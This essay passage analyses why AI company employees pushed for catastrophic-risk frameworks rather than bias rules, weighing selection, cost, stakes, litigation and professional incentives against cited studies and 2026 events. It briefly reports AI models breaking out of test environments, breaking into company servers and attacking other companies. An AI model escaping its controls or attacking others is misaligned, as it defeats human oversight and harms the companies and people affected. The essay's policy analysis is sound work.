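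### Removal of other advocates

Timnit Gebru's departure from Google in 2020 and the layoffs of 2022 and 2023 removed many of the people most likely to press a company about bias. Others never joined a company and worked at universities and campaign groups instead, and some saw the companies as the problem.

If this account is right, research on bias should have declined inside companies and continued outside them. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, examined 9,439 generative AI papers that five companies and six American universities published between January 2020 and March 2025. They classed 1,178 as safety or reliability research and concluded that only academics still paid attention to ethics and bias. "Only" may be too strong, because their charts leave out categories with fewer than ten papers, but the companies had clearly concentrated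 on alignment and on testing models before release.

A shortage of ethics researchers doesn't explain the imbalance inside AI companies. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted 6,442 papers from 12 conferences by their vocabulary and found 2,959 purely about ethics and 2,874 purely about safety. Since the two literatures are about the same size, the imbalance must come from whom companies employ or what they let people publish. Papers are also an imperfect record of who was pressuring whom, because a company can stop publishing about bias while still paying people to reduce it.

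Google's history is a reason not to give too much weight to the removal of specialists in present harm. Even in 2018, two years before Gebru left, none of the well-known protests at Google was about a biased product. The 2026 protests over military contracts came long after many of these specialists had gone. Ordinary engineers can organise without specialists when a newspaper reveals a contract that disgusts them. Protests about bias may depend on specialists much more, because someone has to measure thousands of a model's decisions before anyone else can see the problem.

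### Division of labour

Companies could be taken to court over discrimination, copyright infringement and injuries to customers long before ChatGPT, so they hand these subjects to lawyers and compliance staff. For example, AI Safety Careers listed a vacancy at Anthropic for a compliance officer who would design programmes for rules such as the European Union's AI Act.

An engineer who finds a legal problem has good reason to raise it quietly. The company's lawyers give confidential advice, and they represent the company, which may be the defendant. An email admitting that a model was trained on pirated books could help the plaintiffs win. For years, researchers could write far more freely about the risk of human extinction, because nobody can sue over an extinction that hasn't happened.

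Strauss and colleagues come closest to testing this. They call companies' secrecy about products in use "an economically rational response to litigation risk and competitive pressure", and note that nearly 30 lawsuits accused AI developers of infringing copyright. If fear of lawsuits kept researchers quiet, the companies should have published least on the subjects that bring lawsuits. The table shows some of their counts, which divide credit for joint papers between institutions. In the last column, I calculate how many papers the companies would have published if they had covered each subject in the same proportion as the universities.

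| Subject | Universities | Companies | Companies, if in proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 53 | 8 | 23 |
| Medicine | 53 | 9 | 23 |
| Finance | 36 | 9 | 15 |
| Persuasion, flattery and similar behaviour | 16 | 6 | 7 |
| Copyright | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Factual and coding errors | 28 | 24 | 12 |

The companies published well below their share of the research on misinformation and medicine, but not on copyright, which had brought them the most lawsuits. Universities, which had little to fear from those suits, also wrote almost nothing about copyright. The companies published twice their share on factual and coding errors, which are present-day faults that annoy paying customers. These counts come from keyword searches and some are tiny, so they can't rule out an effect of litigation, but commercial usefulness explains them better.

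Another test of the explanation is whether staff say less about catastrophic risk as it becomes a legal matter. California now requires large developers to follow their frameworks, and Nolan points out that Anthropic and OpenAI would have to disclose risks, perhaps including existential ones, to investors before listing their shares. Yet Evan Hubinger published his estimate of the chance of extinction when Anthropic was weeks from an expected listing, and so far staff have become more outspoken. They might be more careful about discussing a suspected breach of the framework, which would expose the company to liability more directly than a forecast does.

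The division-of-labour explanation is also hard to disprove, because confidential advice leaves little public evidence. Company lawyers may have secured large product changes that outsiders never heard about. If so, people whose job prevented them from signing letters were pressing companies over bias and liability all along.

### Cost

A rule about future models requires little of a company until a model reaches the threshold. But models are already biased, so a framework that required a company to stop whenever it found measurable discrimination would probably block its next release.

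Suppose that a three-month delay costs $225 million. If a company thinks there is a 5% chance that a model will cross its biological-weapons threshold within a year, a rule requiring a delay at that threshold has an expected cost of about $11 million. If the current model already breaks a similar rule about another danger, that rule costs the full $225 million. An executive who cared equally about both dangers would find it much easier to agree to the rule about biological weapons.

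Leaders should then become less willing to accept limits as the dangerous abilities get closer. Two changes fit this prediction. In 2023 OpenAI's Sam Altman urged the US Senate to introduce federal licensing and outside audits, but by 2025 he was telling Congress that requiring government approval would be "disastrous" for American leadership in AI, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency Engagement* (2025). Anthropic also dropped its promise to pause. Both companies were also responding to a political climate that had turned towards competition, so cost is unlikely to be the only reason for either change.

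Cost explains much less about what staff asked for. Some employees may choose campaigns they expect to win, but those who wanted a slowdown were asking for something far more expensive than a bias audit. A company could also adopt a cheap rule on bias, such as a promise to publish test results before each release, with no duty to stop. NVIDIA and Cohere mention discrimination in policies that have no capability thresholds. If cost alone determined what companies adopted, more of them should have done the same to please critics at little expense. Perhaps they didn't because nobody with influence asked them to.

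### Stakes

Hubinger estimates a more than 10% chance of extinction within a decade, or about 1% a year, which is several times the ordinary risk of death for a healthy 30-year-old. Anyone who believes this has a personal reason to act and to fear for their children.

One explanation is that well-paid engineers are less exposed to most present harms than to extinction. They can hire a lawyer if a bank's model turns them down, and employers compete to recruit them, but their money and skills wouldn't protect them from extinction. This explanation is uncomfortable for staff because it implies that they took up the danger that threatened people like themselves.

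Critics doubt that the fear is sincere. Axios reported that many people took Hubinger's post for a blunder or for fear marketing, because Anthropic was preparing for a listing that could value it at $2 trillion. Investors might well conclude that such a dangerous technology must also be powerful. But Coxon claimed in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that executives and senior researchers express fear in private and tone it down for the press. He had given up his unvested shares, so he had little to gain from a higher valuation. Axios also wrote that its journalists had talked to dozens of people inside the companies for months, and that these people sounded increasingly spooked. Some of the fear may be useful to the companies, but it is hard to believe that most of it is an act.

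If staff are responding to danger as they see it, they should become more worried as models improve. Several comments on the 2026 petition *Pacing the Frontier* support this. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that the recent pace of progress had shocked him even after three years of testing what models could do. Micah Carroll, who works on misaligned models at OpenAI, worried that new models were arriving every couple of weeks and leaving a shrinking margin for error. More than 1,300 people signed the petition, while about 120 current and former employees supported California's bill in 2024. That comparison overstates the growth in concern, since the companies had grown and many of their leaders backed the petition.

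People don't always act as though they believe their own risk estimates. Hubinger and Samuel Marks both warned of extinction while keeping their jobs at Anthropic. Marks wrote that companies keep building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors, and some worried employees may stay because they share that fear. Axios suggests that a figure like 10% can be a researcher's shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Self-interest also fails to explain the protests at Google. Hundreds of engineers at DeepMind in London objected to helping build American drones, though none expected to be targeted by one. Many employees evidently care about harm to strangers, and it remains odd that they have applied this concern to weapons but seldom to biased software.

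### Professional reward

Work on catastrophic risk also offers attractive careers. A researcher who learns how to detect a model deceiving its testers has solved a technical problem, can publish the result and may see colleagues use it within weeks. MATS advertises that its fellows have more than 150 papers and 7,400 citations. By contrast, Roytburg and Miller report that engineers often complain that calls for justice or inclusion are hard to turn into changes to a model. People who worry about extinction can also reach senior positions. In September 2026 Paul Christiano, who had designed much of the original idea for the frameworks, joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee. He wrote at the time that if superintelligence arrived without better alignment, people would probably lose control of it permanently.

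However, bias research is also publishable. Researchers have published nearly equal numbers of ethics and safety papers, and they have defined many precise measures of fairness. The reward for focusing on catastrophic risk must therefore come from within AI companies, such as from what colleagues admire and what managers can use.

The structure of the field partly supports this. Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1% of collaborations linked people in the same category, and 5% of papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics. A safety researcher's co-authors, referees and future employers are therefore mostly other safety researchers, whose good opinion depends on work they recognise. The separation is less complete than these figures suggest, because 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields.

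Incentives may also influence which catastrophic risks people work on. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) reviewed what Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. It listed potential gaps in that research, including the dangers that arise when several AI systems interact and methods for building systems that are safe by design. The companies may have neglected these subjects because they were less useful for improving the next model. Both are technical and obviously relevant to catastrophe, so neither fear nor publishability easily explains the neglect.

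Professional reward is weakest as an explanation for the staff who don't do safety research. Coxon worked on making models more capable, as did many signers of the July petition. They would publish and build less in a slowdown, and Coxon gained no papers by resigning.

### The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety

Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a harsher version of several of these explanations. Before any company had a framework, Gebru's *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’* (2022) described a mostly white and male movement that had gained alarming influence over AI research and, she thought, was creating a race to spread harmful systems. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the institute Gebru founded, summarises her later paper with Torres. "TESCREAL" is their acronym for a group of ideologies that includes transhumanism, effective altruism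 and longtermism. They trace the ambition to build human-level AI to the twentieth-century eugenics movement, and argue that supporters of this ambition talk about "safety" while building systems that harm marginalised groups and avoiding responsibility for the damage.

One can reject the history and still accept the complaint about attention. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set it out as a formal argument:

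1. Talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they advocate self-regulation, helps companies steer public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm AI is doing now.
3. So it does distract from that harm.

They find little evidence for the causal claims. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in 2023, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that than talk of extinction, and more investment could also pay for work on present harms. Academics and civil society groups, as well as executives, signed a well-known 2023 statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on this risk, so he is not neutral, but the objection to the causal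 claims still seems right. It doesn't answer the more modest charge that executives found extinction a convenient subject because it let them sound responsible without changing their products.

Defenders of the focus on catastrophe mainly argue from its severity. *Big bang, low bar* replies to a Nature editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday. It applies the basic risk-management principle that the worse an outcome would be, the less likely it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people amounts to eight million expected deaths. Critics reply that nobody knows whether the chance is one in 1,000 or one in a billion, and that by this reasoning a large enough imagined disaster would justify neglecting every real victim. Much of the disagreement is over whether the probability can be estimated at all. The models that broke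 out of test environments in 2026 made loss of control look less speculative, although breaking into a company's servers is still far less than what it would take to kill everyone.

A second defence is that the law already dealt with present harms. In 2023, courts could hear discrimination and injury claims, but no American law required companies to test for catastrophic abilities. Lawmakers were also paying attention to bias and misinformation. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by AI committees in US states with research on how people use computers. Misinformation appeared in 44% of the committee reports, but only 13% mentioned cyberattacks, weapons or mass harm, compared with 57% of the research papers. Staff who pressed for catastrophic-risk rules were therefore filling a gap. But legal rights do little for a job applicant who never learns that a model rejected them, and without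 researchers inside the company, nobody may ever check the model for bias.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of existential risk makes people less concerned about AI's present harms. In three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, participants read headlines about existential risk, immediate harms or benefits, while a control group read none. The existential-risk headlines made people think AI more capable of causing catastrophe but did not consistently reduce their concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. In one experiment, participants who had read those headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result at the edge of statistical significance. A larger third experiment found no such effect.

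We can't infer from five headlines how years on a safety team affect a person, and companies don't allocate money and jobs the way the public divides its concern. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of the field, accepts that the experiments are evidence against simple distraction in individuals, but leaves the question open for institutions, research funding and regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible.

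The evidence from inside companies is suggestive at best. Strauss and colleagues blame both commercial incentives and a philosophy of existential risk for the neglect of products in use, but their counts can't separate the two causes. Google weakened its weapons pledge and strengthened its safety framework on the same day, which looks like substitution but may have been a coincidence. Alex Turner is a good counterexample among individuals. He was known for research on why AI systems might seek power, and he then led much of the campaign at Google against surveillance and autonomous weapons. Nobody appears to have measured whether companies that hire more people to work on catastrophic risk end up with fewer working on bias.

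### What staff asked for and what companies gave

Selection and stakes explain most of what staff demanded. They reinforce each other, because a company that recruits people who take superhuman AI seriously will have employees who react strongly when a model breaks out of its test environment. Selection better explains the difference between Anthropic and Google, while stakes better explain why so many more people spoke up in 2026 than in 2024. Removal explains much of the silence about bias, and the division of labour explains some of the silence about liability.

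Concessions followed a different pattern. Google gave up Project Maven in 2018, and OpenAI released former staff from their non-disparagement agreements in 2024. Neither concession had much to do with extinction, and neither threatened the company's main business. Anthropic's employees were the most worried in the industry, but nobody persuaded the company to keep its promise to pause. Across these cases, a request's cost to the company predicts the outcome better than its subject does. The main exception is OpenAI's expensive safeguards in 2026, which came after its models had attacked other companies.

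Company leaders could also agree more easily to demands about catastrophic risk because they shared the concern. Altman and two other senior figures at OpenAI had signed the statement on extinction in 2023, before any company had published a framework. An employee who raised the subject with them was asking for action on something they had already called a global priority, whereas they had made no comparable statement about bias.

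The table gives a rough judgement of each explanation, and the evidence most likely to change it.

| Explanation | What staff demanded | What companies granted | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Explains a lot | Explains some, where it also shaped the leadership | Surveys of recruits before they join and two years later |
| Removal | Explains much of the silence on bias | Explains a little | Numbers of ethics staff at each company, year by year |
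| Division of labour | Explains some of the silence on liability | Unclear, because the advice is secret | Internal emails that emerge in lawsuits |
| Cost | Explains little | Explains a lot | A company's response to a cheap, well-supported demand on bias |
| Stakes | Explains a lot, especially since 2024 | Explains some, where leaders share the fear | Whether staff relax if models become easier to control |
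| Professional reward | Explains a little | Explains some of the choice of tests | The views of staff who publish nothing |

Employees could run the most useful of these tests themselves by making a demand about bias. Suppose 300 people at OpenAI asked the company to publish discrimination tests before each release, with no obligation to delay anything. If it agreed, the lack of such rules would be due more to staff never having pressed for them than to resistance from leaders. If it refused such a small request, fear of lawsuits would look like a much stronger explanation than it does now.
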